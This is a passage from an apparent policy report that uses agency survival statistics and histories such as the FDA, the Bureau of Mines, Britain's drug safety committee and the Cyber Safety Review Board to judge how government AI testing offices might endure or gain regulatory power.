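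About half of the 142 agencies had ended by 2011, and those that changed their missions before Congress acted were more likely to end. Agencies that changed in response to new legislation were more likely to survive. This suggests that a testing office would take a risk by widening its own role, as Pinchot did when he began charging for the use of the forests. The result may overstate that risk, however, because an agency that already expects trouble has a strong reason to rewrite its mission.

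Staff losses are easier to measure, and there is plenty of data on the federal cuts of 2025 and 2026. Federal employment fell 9.9%, from 2,313,216 in September 2024 to 2,084,618 in January 2026, according to Eos' *The State of the Science 1 Year On*. *Trump slashed 95,000 jobs across science agencies* (Bravender, 2026) cites a count by the nonpartisan nonprofit Partnership for Public Service, which found that science agencies had lost nearly 12% of their staff by December 2025. In the physical sciences, APS News (2026) found a 12% drop in one year, compared with 8% over the previous 26 years.

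Alaska lost 36.7% of its federal science employees between September 2024 and February 2026. Government Executive (2026) reports that the Partnership attributed the loss to cuts at land agencies such as the Forest Service, which Pinchot's bureau became. Because the Forest Service still exists, a survival study using Lewis's method would record only that it survived another year.

An agency can lose expertise faster than its headcount suggests. An analysis of personnel records by the journal Science found that 14% of the people with doctorates in science, technology or health whom the federal government employed at the end of 2024 left in 2025. About 14% of the whole federal workforce, or 335,192 people, also left that year, so this figure alone doesn't show that experts were more likely to leave. But the research agencies replaced fewer of the experts they lost. At 14 of these agencies, 11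 scientists with doctorates left for each one who joined, while the totals for the whole government imply at most about three departures per hire.

A statute gave these staff little protection. CBPP's *Administration's Radical Personnel Cuts Bypassed Congress and Lacked Transparency* explains that the administration began the cuts without asking Congress, and Brookings' *How many people can the federal government lose before it crashes?* describes the cuts as often defying existing law. A policy brief from American University (2026) found that agencies' work suffered most where the administration disliked the agency. Lewis's finding that statutory bodies are half as likely to end therefore applies to their legal existence, and gives no reason to expect that codifying the US centre would keep its testers in their jobs.

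### A base rate for a young office

A sensible starting estimate is that a young federal office without a statute has a 5% chance of being formally abolished each year. In the post-1946 data, the average risk is just under 4% a year, and statutory bodies account for about half of the agency-years. If non-statutory bodies face twice the risk of statutory ones, the annual risk is about 5.2% for non-statutory bodies and 2.6% for statutory ones. At 5% a year, an office has a 23% chance of being abolished within five years and a 40% chance within ten.

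The yearly figure would be closer to 4% under a president from the founder's party and closer to 6.5% under one from the other party. A stricter definition of death, like the one applied to the New Deal bodies, would lower these numbers, while the higher risk in the early years would raise them. Anything from 3% to 8% a year is defensible. At those rates, the chance that the office will be gone in ten years ranges from about one in four to more than one in two.

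Even this range assumes that AI offices resemble the agencies in the sample. Those agencies were large enough to appear in the Manual, and the records stop in 1997. They were all American, so the estimate is a weaker guide to the UK institute, and weaker still to the European AI Office, which has statutory powers.

None of these studies gives a similar rate for how often agencies are hollowed out. Calculating one would require tracking the staff, budgets and duties of several hundred agencies from their founding, as Lewis tracked their legal existence. The science agencies lost nearly 12% of their staff in 15 months. That is a single episode under one administration, but it suggests that the US centre is considerably more likely to lose many of its experts in a given year than to be abolished.

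## Small agencies that gained power after disasters, and some that did not

Individual histories can show how a weak agency became strong, which survival counts cannot. In the best-known American case, a government chemistry bureau grew into the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can keep a medicine off the market. Federal mine inspectors gained power more slowly, starting in a research bureau that had no right to enter a mine.

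Both gained their strongest powers after disasters. Even without the offices, the disasters might have led to the same laws or to worse-drafted ones, so it helps to ask separately whether each law would have passed and whether it would have been as well designed. The table also covers a British factory inspectorate and three American bodies that never became regulators.

| Body | First powers and size | Trigger | Later powers | What the office contributed |
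|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Chemistry, later the FDA | 1906: act against impure or mislabelled goods; 239 field staff by 1937 | 1937 poisoning, about 105 deaths; thalidomide birth defects abroad | 1938: safety review before sale; 1962: proof that drugs work | Most of the content of the 1938 bill; the review that held back thalidomide |
| Bureau of Mines | 1910: research and investigation only | Explosions that killed 111 in 1947, 119 in 1951 and 78 in 1968 | 1941: entry; 1952: orders to withdraw miners; 1969: fines for all violations | Knowledge of causes, a safety code, experienced inspectors |
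| Alkali Inspectorate (UK) | 1863: enforce one limit on acid gas; five inspectors | No single disaster | 1874: a tighter limit; 1881: more industries | Measurements of what factories released |
| National Transportation Safety Board | 1920s: investigate air crashes (predecessor body) | Air crashes | 1970s: independence, but no power to regulate | Findings that regulators and pilots use |
| Office of Technology Assessment | 1972: advise Congress | None | None; Congress ended its funding in 1995 | Reports |
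| Cyber Safety Review Board | 2022: review cyber incidents; 15 to 20 part-time members | Chinese hacking of US networks | None; dismissed in 2025 | Three reports |

### From testing food to approving drugs

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the Agriculture Department's Bureau of Chemistry find and remove impure or mislabelled food and drugs sold across state lines. Reason Foundation's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of Carpenter's history of the FDA, calls these powers limited. Harvey Wiley, the bureau's chief, expected to need little more. He thought his chemists would test products and point out violations, and the makers would then comply (Junod 2018, *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug*).

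Many makers did not, and the courts narrowed the law. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that the ban on false labels did not cover claims about what a medicine could cure. Congress extended the ban to those claims the next year, but officials had to prove that a claim was fraudulent as well as false, which protected sellers who believed their useless remedies worked. Cavers, in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, mentions a product that began as a horse liniment and was later sold as a cure for tuberculosis. The government spent ten years and $75,000 getting that claim off the label. The act also did not ban drugs for being dangerous.

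Cavers, a law professor who helped draft the replacement for the 1906 act, writes that one administration after another ignored criticism of the act, including the FDA's own. Then Rexford Tugwell, a new assistant secretary of agriculture, asked the FDA's head, Walter Campbell, whether the law was adequate. Campbell confirmed its weaknesses, and in 1933 Tugwell got President Roosevelt's permission to revise it. FDA officials and department lawyers made up most of the drafting group, and most of the ideas came from the FDA.

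These officials had learned from years of enforcement where the old law failed. Fruit growers, for example, used sprays containing lead and arsenic, and some of the poison stayed on the fruit. The FDA enforced limits on the residue, but the limits had no legal force. In a contested case, the agency had to prove that the fruit exceeded the limit and then persuade a jury that such a small amount was dangerous. The new bill gave such limits the force of law, so the government would only have to prove that the fruit exceeded them. A legislator with no experience of these trials would probably not have known about this problem.

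The FDA could not legally spend public money on lobbying Congress, but it could exhibit products that the 1906 act allowed. A reporter named the exhibition the "Chamber of Horrors". *Part II* of the FDA's official history lists an eyelash dye that blinded at least one woman, a tonic containing radium, and a worthless diabetes remedy.

The bill was still before Congress in the autumn of 1937, when the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug against infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but did not test its safety, and no law required it to. Soon afterwards, Cavers put the deaths at between 73 and just over 90. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* (1995) gives the later figure of 105, which The Scientist's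 *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* divides into 71 adults and 34 children.

Nearly all of the FDA's 239 field inspectors and chemists joined the search for the product. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes an inspector who found one bottle on a patient's grave, where the family had placed it by custom. The searchers recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons. The FDA had the power to seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir" rather than a "solution". "Elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none. Campbell complained publicly that he had to proceed on a "technical and trivial charge of misbranding" and called for a stronger law.

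Roosevelt signed that law in June 1938, 32 years after the 1906 act. For the first time, the FDA could stop a drug before anyone took it. A company had to send the government evidence that a new drug was safe, and could then sell it unless officials refused within 60 days, or up to 180 if they needed more time. The law also authorised factory inspections and let the FDA seek court injunctions.

### What the FDA added to the 1938 act

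Congress would probably have passed some food and drug law in the 1930s even without the FDA's draft, and Cavers thought there was seldom reason to doubt that. Manufacturers depended on public goodwill and feared that an outright victory would make them look as if they had something to hide. Most of them wanted a law narrow enough to leave their business alone but respectable enough to end the argument. Lawyers for trade associations wrote rival bills along these lines, and Cavers saw a real risk that one would pass. The FDA's draft therefore had more effect on the law's content than on whether Congress passed one.

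Cavers admitted that he was not a neutral witness. But the sequence of bills supports his account, because several features of the FDA's 1933 draft survived five years of industry amendments and became part of the act in weaker form.

The FDA gained the power to review new drugs because of the disaster. In 1933, the drafters had instructions to keep the FDA as a policing body that acted after an offence, and Cavers doubted that a full licensing system was politically possible or that officials would know how to run one. He also thought the deaths might well have occurred even if Congress had passed the original bill. The review clause first appeared after the poisoning, in a separate bill that the Senate passed without debate.

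The FDA had spent years preparing a stronger law but had not prepared the drug clause that became its most important part. This weakens the hope that an office will have the right measure ready when a crisis comes. The FDA did have a nearly finished bill that Congress could add the clause to. Without that bill, Congress might have passed the drug clause alone and left the rest of the 1906 act in place. The Agriculture Department, which then included the FDA, also gave Congress a detailed report on the deaths.

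Opposition to the bill continued after the deaths. Ballentine, in an article first published in the FDA's own magazine, presents the disaster as the event that got a stalled bill moving, but Cavers describes another serious fight in the spring of 1938, over apples. Growers who disliked the limits on spray residue persuaded a House committee to add a clause that let any one of more than 80 district courts block a regulation nationwide. The secretary of agriculture replied that keeping the 1906 act would be better than accepting the clause, and negotiators from the two chambers softened it. The department's willingness to give up its own bill seems to have improved the final text.

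The FDA's draft would have let it police advertisements for food, drugs and cosmetics as well as their labels, but it lost the fight over advertising to the Federal Trade Commission. The commission already supervised advertising, though it could do little more than order an advertiser to stop, and it lobbied hard to keep the job. In 1936 the House voted 190 to 70 against a compromise that would have given the FDA only the advertisements that affected health. Two years later some members tried to add fines for false advertising to a bill that strengthened the commission, and the committee chairman told the House that the commission opposed the fines. Cavers was on the FDA's side in this dispute, but the votes are on record. The dispute shows that an existing office can also stand in the way of a stronger rule, by defending its jurisdiction or its gentler methods.

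### Thalidomide

From the late 1950s, the sedative thalidomide caused thousands of severe birth defects in Europe and Australia. In the United States, an FDA medical officer named Frances Kelsey repeatedly told the company seeking to sell it that its safety evidence was inadequate. This kept the company's application from taking effect automatically after 60 days under the 1938 act, and the drug never went on general sale. In 1962 Congress amended the act to make companies prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe.

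As in 1938, the bill was already pending. The episode is the best case for the platform claim, because the FDA used the power it had gained after one disaster to prevent most of the harm from another, and then received more power. But by 1962 the FDA was no longer a weak office, since it had been deciding which new drugs could go on sale for 24 years. The episode is therefore better evidence of how a regulator expands than of how an advisory body becomes one.

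The thalidomide case also complicates the idea that officials gain power by doing well. If Kelsey had approved the drug, many American children would have been born with the same injuries as children abroad, and Congress would have been under even more pressure to act. An office that prevents a disaster removes one of the main reasons for a stronger law. Here, the foreign cases provided that reason instead.

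### Fifty-nine years at the Bureau of Mines

An explosion at Monongah, West Virginia, killed at least 361 coal miners in 1907. Congress created the Bureau of Mines in 1910, after a decade in which coal mining had killed more than 2,000 Americans a year. According to the Cry Wolf Project's *Mine Safety Act of 1910*, industry advocates led by a former governor of West Virginia proposed a research bureau, which they expected to advise mine operators, mainly on raising output. The law denied the bureau's employees "any right or authority" over the inspection of mines. This looks like the kind of founding bargain Moe described, in which the people an agency will oversee help decide how weak it is.

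*Legislative History of U.S. Mine Safety and Health*, published by today's regulator, the Mine Safety and Health Administration, lists when federal inspectors gained each power. In 1941, 31 years after the bureau was founded in 1910, they gained the right to enter coal mines but had no standards to enforce. In 1952, after 42 years, they gained the power to order miners out of a mine in imminent danger. The government could fine an operator for defying such an order, but not for breaking a safety standard. Fines became mandatory for all violations in 1969, after 59 years. If the US centre, founded in 2023, also took 42 years to gain the power to halt dangerous activity, it would have that power in 2065.

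The delay came despite early knowledge of how to prevent mine disasters. Forbes (1954), in *The Federal Coal Mine Safety Act*, writes that investigators soon discovered the causes and the means of prevention, and told the industry. The disasters continued. Forbes was the bureau's director at the time, so his account amounts to an admission that research and advice had failed to solve the problem. They could also prove insufficient for an AI office that can find dangers but not order anyone to remove them.

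The main changes in coal mine safety law followed explosions. One at Centralia, Illinois, killed 111 miners in March 1947, and Congress passed the first federal safety standards for coal mines that year. But the standards had no enforcement provisions and expired after twelve months. In December 1951, another explosion killed 119 men at West Frankfort, also in Illinois. President Truman urged Congress to act a month later and signed a compromise law in July (Truman 1952). *Coal* recounts that members of Congress had introduced stronger versions, which others considered too drastic. Truman's *Statement by the President Upon Signing an Amendment* calls the law a significant step, but e-WV, the online West Virginia encyclopedia, describes it as full of loopholes and says he signed it reluctantly. The law exempted every mine with fewer than 15 workers.

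The 1969 act followed an explosion that killed 78 miners at Farmington, West Virginia, in 1968. MSHA's *Federal Coal Mine and Safety Act of 1969* also attributes the act to growing awareness of black lung, a disease caused by coal dust. Earlier laws often lacked strong provisions and money for enforcement, according to West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *President Nixon Signs Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act*.

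The deaths seem sufficient to explain the timing of the laws, and these accounts contain no claim that the bureau brought them about. But the bureau probably affected their content. Westfield (1962) records in *IC 8133 Administration Of The Federal Coal-Mine Safety Act, 1952-61* that the bureau's director issued a federal safety code in July 1946 after consulting mine managers and unions, and that federal inspectors then used it. When Congress wanted mandatory standards in 1952, it could draw on six years' experience with a written code and eleven years of federal inspections.

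The disasters also affected what the laws covered. The 1952 act concentrated on preventing major accidents, although miners also died one at a time, in rock falls that few people outside the industry noticed. *Coal-Mining Safety in the Progressive Period* describes a telephone call that the researcher Crystal Eastman overheard in 1907. A coroner's deputy offered a reporter the story of a man killed by falling slate, and the reporter evidently turned it down. A law written after an explosion is likely to deal mainly with explosions. An office that has collected figures on less dramatic deaths can correct for this, but only if legislators are willing to listen.

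The bureau may even have delayed effective regulation, by letting Congress show that it had responded to the Monongah disaster. No one can know what Congress would have done after 1910 without it. But Congress took three decades to give the bureau even the right to enter mines, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that an office, once created, steadily gains power.

The bureau did not keep the powers it eventually received. Its parent, the Interior Department, was also responsible for developing mineral resources. In 1973 the interior secretary moved safety enforcement to a separate agency to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Congress transferred that agency to the Labor Department in 1977 and gave it its present name. The bureau closed in 1996, though *One Hundred Years of Federal Mining Safety and Health Research* (Breslin, 2010) traces its safety research into other parts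 of government.

### A British inspectorate with one rule

Britain's Alkali Inspectorate began with less to do than either American body, but it could already enforce a rule. Factories that made alkali for soap and glass released hydrochloric acid gas, which killed trees and crops for miles. After landowners complained, Parliament passed the Alkali Act of 1863, which made the factories capture at least 95% of the gas. The chemist Robert Angus Smith and four assistants inspected factories across the whole country.

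Most factories soon complied. But the industry was growing, and a factory that tripled its output could lawfully release three times as much acid as before. Smith's measurements showed this. In 1874, 11 years after the first rule, Parliament limited the acid in each cubic foot of escaping gas. No single disaster prompted the change. In 1881 Parliament extended the inspectors' work to other chemical factories.

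Parliament might have tightened the law without Smith, since landowners were still complaining, but it would probably have struggled to choose a workable limit without someone who had been measuring the gas. The case suggests that an office can learn more by enforcing a narrow, binding rule than by giving broad advice, because its inspectors soon find out where the rule fails.

### Bodies that stayed advisory

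The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and publishes their causes and its recommendations, but it does not regulate anyone. The Federal Aviation Administration decides what airlines and aircraft makers must do. In *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), a hearing transcript from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, the cybersecurity researcher Trey Herr dates the NTSB's first predecessor to the 1920s and its present form to the 1970s, with long disputes in between over its size and independence. Another witness, Tarah Wheeler, said that the investigation of a 1935 crash that killed a US senator improved air safety and eventually contributed to the NTSB's creation.

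Over half a century of growth, the board therefore gained independence but not regulatory power. The same outcome could be a success for an AI office, but the arrangement works because a regulator with real authority receives the board's findings. Herr made the same point when he told the senators that neither board was meant to have influence on its own.

The Office of Technology Assessment had no such partner outside Congress. Congress created it in 1972 to give its members neutral analysis of scientific questions, and stopped funding it in 1995. The founding law stayed in force, so the office lost its appropriation but kept its authorisation. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* recommends reviving it and argues that expertise established by statute is more likely to survive a change of administration. That may be true when the president changes, but in this case Congress itself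 cut the funding. Senators from both parties have since proposed reviving the office, without success.

The Cyber Safety Review Board ended much sooner. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security then appointed experts from government and industry to study major cyber incidents. The members had other full-time jobs and could not choose their cases or compel anyone to give evidence. Wheeler complained that the board's first two reports were too bland to be useful.

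The Cyber Safety Review Board's third report examined a 2023 breach in which hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft's email service and copied about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The board, an advisory body, publicly blamed a series of avoidable failures at Microsoft. Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy and national security* (2025) reports that the company's president accepted responsibility for every problem the board identified.

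The board's reputation did not protect it. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed its members while they were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign that had penetrated at least nine American telecommunications companies. Krebs on Security (2025) reports 15 dismissals, while The Record's *Senators call on Trump admin to reinstate cyber review board* puts the board's membership at 20. The department said it was eliminating the misuse of resources. A senior official later promised to reconstitute the board "at the right time", according to Cybersecurity Dive.

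Nearly two years later, that time had not come. In November 2026, failures hit Microsoft's email, the national air traffic system and a classified network at the National Security Agency within days of each other. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) found no federal agency that had published a single account covering all three. *Quo iisti CSRB?* (Rosenzweig, 2026) objects that the public has to rely on the affected organisations' own explanations. The old board might not have reviewed these failures, since officials blamed accidents and all three of its past reviews concerned attackers or a security flaw. Even so, the board could have been useful here if it had still had members.

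The board may still serve as a model for a new one. In September 2026 Senator Ed Markey proposed an independent board for cybersecurity and AI incidents that could compel evidence. In November a Republican and a Democrat in the House introduced a bill for a similar body inside the federal cybersecurity agency. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them by 3 January 2027. If one eventually becomes law, the new body will have to recruit its staff from scratch.

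Industry support already comes with conditions. At the 2024 hearing, a technology trade association asked for a ban on regulators using anything that companies told a permanent board. The House bill to codify the US centre contains a similar ban.

### Why famous successes mislead

Histories like the FDA's are easy to find because the FDA became powerful. Many other small offices closed or stayed small, and few people write books about them. A reader who studies only the successes will find a skilled office before every strong law and may conclude that the office caused the law.

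An invented example shows the error. Suppose disasters strike 30 areas of risk that have a small expert office and 30 that have none, and a strong law follows in 12 areas of each group. Someone who collects stories about offices that grew will find 12. Yet the offices made no difference to whether a law passed, because strong laws followed just as often in areas without one. If a law had followed in only 6 of the 30 areas without an office, having an office would have doubled the chance of a strong law after a disaster. The 12 stories would be the same in either case, and nobody has counted the real figures for areas without an office.

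Congress had no federal car safety regulator to build on when it created one in 1966, after Ralph Nader criticized car makers, so an existing office is not a necessary first step. An office and a disaster together are also not always enough. The bureau was already 37 years old when 111 people died at Centralia, yet nobody could enforce the standards that followed, and they soon expired.

People also pick out the disasters in hindsight. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), a study of the 1938 act, says scholars commonly claim that regulation follows a crisis or scandal. But a bill may spend five years in Congress, as the bill for the 1938 act did, and in a dangerous industry something terrible is likely to happen in any five years, so a disaster will probably precede the law whether or not it caused the law to pass. Scholars still disagree even about why the 1906 act passed,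 and Law and Libecap weigh several rival explanations in *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*.

For these reasons, the cases are better evidence about how laws were designed than about why they passed. Comparing the 1933 draft with the 1938 act shows which clauses came from officials who had lost cases under the old law. It doesn't show whether Congress would have acted without those officials, because we can't observe the 1930s without the FDA.

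## Voluntary testing schemes that became law, and some that did not

An agency can examine products even when no law makes companies submit them. The US centre tests AI models this way, and older agencies did much the same with medicines, crops, cosmetics and genetic experiments. Parliament turned Britain's medicines scheme into law within five years, while Congress took fifty years to replace a voluntary cosmetics register with legal duties. The American scheme for genetically engineered crops is still voluntary after three decades. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, stopped its central review of gene therapy trials in 2019.

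### Britain's Committee on Safety of Drugs

Until 1963 a company in Britain could sell most new drugs on its own responsibility. After the thalidomide birth defects became known, ministers asked a group of medical advisers what to do. Most of the group recommended a voluntary scheme, in which independent experts would review a company's tests before it tried a drug on patients and again before it sold the drug. Two members dissented and called for a thorough change in the law. In April 1963 the government told Parliament that it was already reviewing the law with a view to legislation, but didn't want safety checks to wait for it (Hansard, 1963).

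The Committee on Safety of Drugs began work at the start of 1964 under Sir Derrick Dunlop, a former professor of therapeutics at Edinburgh. Its members were unpaid practising doctors. The full-time staff included nine doctors and three pharmacists, according to *Drug Safety Control in the United Kingdom* by Mansel-Jones (1971), the committee's medical assessor. If the staff doubted something in a submission, they telephoned the company's medical director instead of waiting for the next meeting. According to The Spectator's *Red taping drugs* (1970), the committee took under three months on average to decide whether a drug could go on sale, far less than any comparable system abroad.

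The committee's decisions had no legal force, but manufacturers had agreed to submit their new products and accept its verdicts, and they did. Wilson explains in *Living with Drugs*, a magazine column written while the committee was at work, that the manufacturers knew the alternative was legislation, "the last thing they want". He adds that the committee formally turned down few drugs because companies with weak evidence usually withdrew their applications first. A count of refusals would therefore understate the committee's influence.

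The threat of legislation only partly explains why companies cooperated. Suppose a review costs a company 5, in arbitrary units, and a statute would cost it 40. If refusing the review would raise the chance of a statute by 25 percentage points, refusal has an expected cost of 10, so the company submits. But the British government had already announced that it was working towards a statute, so defiance could only have brought the law forward or made it harsher, which is a weaker threat. Companies probably also cared about the medical profession, which had promised its own cooperation, because doctors might well have avoided a drug that the committee had rejected.

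### What the Medicines Act took over

The Medicines Act 1968 turned the committee's clearance for a trial into a clinical trial certificate, and its clearance for sale into a product licence. Ministers now issued the licences, on the advice of a successor committee organised much like the old one. Dunlop became chairman of the Medicines Commission, a new body that advised on wider policy. The licensing system took effect in 1971.

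Among the act's new provisions, Mansel-Jones singles out the licensing of manufacturers and wholesalers, with five inspectors to visit factories. Until then, nobody had independently checked whether small firms making standard preparations met the official standards. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, notes that the act also required officials to judge whether a drug worked. A company facing refusal gained the right to put its case to the expert committee, and then had 28 days to ask for a hearing by the commission. Telephone calls and goodwill had been enough while refusals were only advice, but legally binding refusals needed a procedure for challenging them.

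The act would probably have passed without Dunlop's committee. Ministers were reviewing the law before the committee first met, and according to The Spectator, Kenneth Robinson, the Labour health minister who introduced the bill, had attacked the voluntary scheme when it was first proposed. The committee more clearly influenced the drafting. Robinson told Parliament, in Hansard's *Medicines Bill*, that without four years of the committee's experience "it would have been a less good Bill". That experience had taught the government to leave room for flexibility and professional judgement. Robinson had some reason to flatter the doctors whose help he still needed, but his testimony carries weight because he had opposed the scheme he was praising.

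The committee may also have made it easier for Britain to delay legislation. Congress tightened American drug law in 1962, while Britain took until 1968. The comparison is loose, because Congress was already considering a bill when the thalidomide news broke. Hansard (1966) records that when an MP pressed Robinson on the delay, he replied that a bill would come when parliamentary time allowed and that industry was meanwhile cooperating fully. The committee itself said in its 1965 report that it had managed without legal powers but wanted the arrangements made permanent in law.

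Parliament copied one of the scheme's gaps along with its strengths. The committee had cleared only new drugs, and the act gave every existing product a "licence of right" without checking its safety, quality or effectiveness. *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos* reports that thousands of drugs received these licences, including Primodos, a hormone pregnancy test. A European directive prompted a systematic review of them, which began only in 1975 and took until 1990.

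The statute also had critics who preferred the old scheme. The Spectator thought that the old scheme already did almost everything the new commission planned to do, and did it more cheaply. Two economists, Hartley and Maynard (1982), reported that clinical trials were delayed under the act and discussed a return to voluntary approval. By then the government had cut the delays by exempting suitable trials from the certificates.

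### Genetically engineered crops

In 1992 the FDA recommended that developers of genetically engineered crops consult it before selling food from those crops. It completed the first consultation in 1994. A developer assesses the safety of its own plant and sends the FDA a summary, and FDA scientists then look for problems such as a new toxin or allergen. If they find none, or the developer resolves them, the agency sends a letter saying it has no questions. The letter is not an approval. FDA's *Programs on Food from New Plant Varieties* explains that the letter reminds developers of their continuing legal duty to sell safe food.

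Developers face no penalty for skipping the consultation, but the seed trade association ASTA (2026) understands that nearly all engineered varieties sold for food have gone through it. ASTA puts the number of completed consultations at about 200, or six or seven a year. The biotechnology industry's association, BIO (2017), said its members did not find the requests for information unduly burdensome. The letter may also reassure food companies that buy the crop, which would give developers a reason to take part even without a threat of legislation.

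In January 2001 the FDA tried to make notice compulsory. Its *Premarket Notice Concerning Bioengineered Foods* (2001) would have required developers to submit their data at least 120 days before sale. The agency stressed that it was not proposing a system of approval, according to BioCentury's *FDA proposes new biotech food policies* (2001). The food retailers' association FMI (2001) pointed out in its comments that the FDA believed every bioengineered food then on the market had already gone through a consultation. The rule would therefore have changed little for existing developers and would mainly have affected any future company that chose not to consult.

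The rule never took effect. An FDA web page from 2012 still called it a proposal. FDA's *Withdrawal of Two Proposed Rules* (2016) dropped two other old proposals, one published on the same day as the crop rule, but did not list the crop rule. The consultations remain voluntary in 2026. The FDA has extended them to genome-edited plants, and in 2024 it added a lighter option, a meeting without a full evaluation. Breakthrough Institute's *FDA Under Trump Should Continue Streamlining Regulations for New Plant Varieties* reports that the meetings continued after the change of administration in 2025, and argues that fewer kinds of plant should need a full consultation.

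The proposal may have stalled partly because the FDA published it two days before George W. Bush succeeded Bill Clinton, when the political appointees who had backed it were about to leave. No disaster made it urgent for their successors. Nearly every company already participated voluntarily, so supporters had few examples of a company that the rule would have caught. These explanations are inferences, and another cause may have mattered more.

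The FDA may yet make a different food notice compulsory. Companies can decide for themselves that an ingredient is "generally recognized as safe" and use it without telling the agency. In July 2026 the federal regulatory agenda included a planned rule that would require them to notify the FDA first. The law firm Venable, in *New Details Emerge on FDA's GRAS Rulemaking* (2026), sees open questions about whether existing statutes allow such a rule. An agency that makes a voluntary scheme compulsory by its own regulation can lose in court, a risk the British government avoided by going to Parliament.

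### The cosmetics register

The FDA's voluntary programme for cosmetics was much weaker, because it involved no safety review. From 1972 the agency invited companies to register their factories and file their products' ingredients, so that it could estimate what was on the market. Companies that stayed out faced no penalty. The agency could not say what share of the industry took part, and FDA's *VCRP Monthly Status Report* (2023) states that the figures do not show the total number of companies or products. In the last month covered, companies filed 222 products.

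President Biden signed the Modernization of Cosmetics Regulation Act on 29 December 2022 as part of a large spending act (Wyand, Tharp and Satterfield, *Revamping Cosmetics Safety and Regulation*). Manufacturers must now register their factories and renew the registration every two years, and the company responsible for a marketed product must list it, according to the FDA (2025). Companies must also report adverse effects and keep evidence that their products are safe. Epstein Becker Green's *FDA Significantly Reforms Cosmetics Regulations for First Time in Over 80 Years* calls the law the first major reform of cosmetics rules since the 1938 act.

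Because the register was incomplete, the FDA had no reliable list of what Americans were putting on their skin. That was a good reason to make registration compulsory, but it was just as good in 1982 or 2002, so it doesn't explain the timing. Including the measure in the spending act helps explain how it passed, since it didn't need a separate vote. The FDA's notices and the law firms' summaries do not explain why Congress was willing to include it that year.

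### Genetic experiments and the NIH

In 1974, scientists who had learned to join DNA from different organisms worried that they might create something dangerous, and asked the NIH for an advisory committee and guidelines. The NIH created the committee that October. A conference at Asilomar, California, proposed safeguards in 1975, and the NIH issued guidelines in June 1976, according to a chronology from the National Academies. Some officials in the health department wanted formal regulations, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight of Gene Transfer Research* (2014), but the department never issued them.

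The guidelines were binding on any institution that took NIH money for this research, according to the NIH's page about the committee. An institution that ignored them could lose the money, a more direct sanction than any Dunlop's committee had. Companies without NIH funding did not have to follow the guidelines, but many did.

The committee, known as the RAC, later reviewed trials of gene therapy, in which doctors insert genes into patients. Jesse Gelsinger, a patient in one of these trials, died in September 1999. The medical journalist Young writes that the committee then received more oversight authority. But its review still had no basis in statute. A statute was less necessary than in Britain after thalidomide, because the FDA already had legal power over the trials.

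That overlap was the official reason for ending the committee's review. In April 2019, after working out the change with the FDA, the NIH stopped accepting gene therapy protocols and safety reports. The NIH (2019) said in its formal notice that existing rules already required researchers to report the same things. Local biosafety committees continued to examine proposed trials, and only about 20% of protocols had ever gone through public review, according to an NIH (2019) list of questions and answers. The committee took a new name and turned to emerging technologies in general, which the NIH considered closer to the committee's original purpose.

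This was a reasonable response to the evidence. Researchers had spent more than four decades joining DNA without causing the kind of outbreak that scientists feared in 1974. Gene therapy still carried risks for patients, but the FDA could stop a dangerous trial, while the committee could only advise. A second national review would have taken researchers' time and probably added little safety.

Some of the criticisms had merit. Third World Network (2020), a campaign group, objected that privately funded laboratories can escape American oversight of genetic engineering, though it accepted that this gap was not new. Young also reported that the NIH was closing its national database of gene therapy studies. The closure is harder to defend than the rest of the change, because a public record can be useful even when the review that produced it is redundant.

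The dismissal of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2025 left a gap, but when the NIH ended its review, the FDA was already doing most of that work with stronger powers. An office's closure is therefore poor evidence that oversight has weakened unless the risk remains and nobody capable has taken over the task.

### When voluntary review becomes law

Four conditions might turn voluntary review into law: a recent disaster, near-universal participation, firms that want their rivals bound by the same rules, and a body ready to take over the reviews.

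| Scheme | Recent disaster | Participation | Firms wanting rivals bound | Body ready to inherit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British drugs | Thalidomide | Near-universal | No sign | Successor committee | Law after 4 years |
| Engineered crops | None | Near-universal | No sign | FDA | Still voluntary |
| Cosmetics | None evident | Incomplete; share unknown | Possible | FDA | Law after 50 years |
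| Genetic experiments | One death, in 1999 | Compulsory for grant recipients; many firms joined | No sign | FDA, for gene therapy | Central trial review ended in 2019 |

Four cases can prove very little about these conditions. If each condition is either present or absent, there are 16 possible combinations, and the table covers at most four. The cases are also not a random sample, and the FDA ran two of them. They can still suggest what to look for elsewhere and rule out claims that a condition is always necessary or always enough.

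A disaster is the most plausible of the four, since the one scheme that began with a disaster became law soonest. The cosmetics law suggests that a disaster isn't necessary, although that law took half a century. Gelsinger's death suggests that a disaster isn't always enough, especially where another agency already has the legal powers.

When nearly every company takes part in a voluntary scheme, a law is easy to comply with because most companies already do what it would require, but it also looks unnecessary. British drug makers and American seed companies took part at similar rates, yet only the British scheme became law. The British government had decided early that it wanted a statute, and treated the voluntary scheme as a stopgap. The FDA's leaders in 2001 did not have time to complete their rule.

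Wide participation also makes the third condition harder to meet, because if every company takes part, there are no rivals for a law to bind. Companies have most reason to ask for a law when they bear the cost of a voluntary scheme and some competitors don't. Cosmetics come closest to this pattern. The Personal Care Products Council's *Voluntary Cosmetic Reporting Program* describes the compulsory system favorably, but a trade association's approval of a law already in force is weak evidence that its members helped bring it about.

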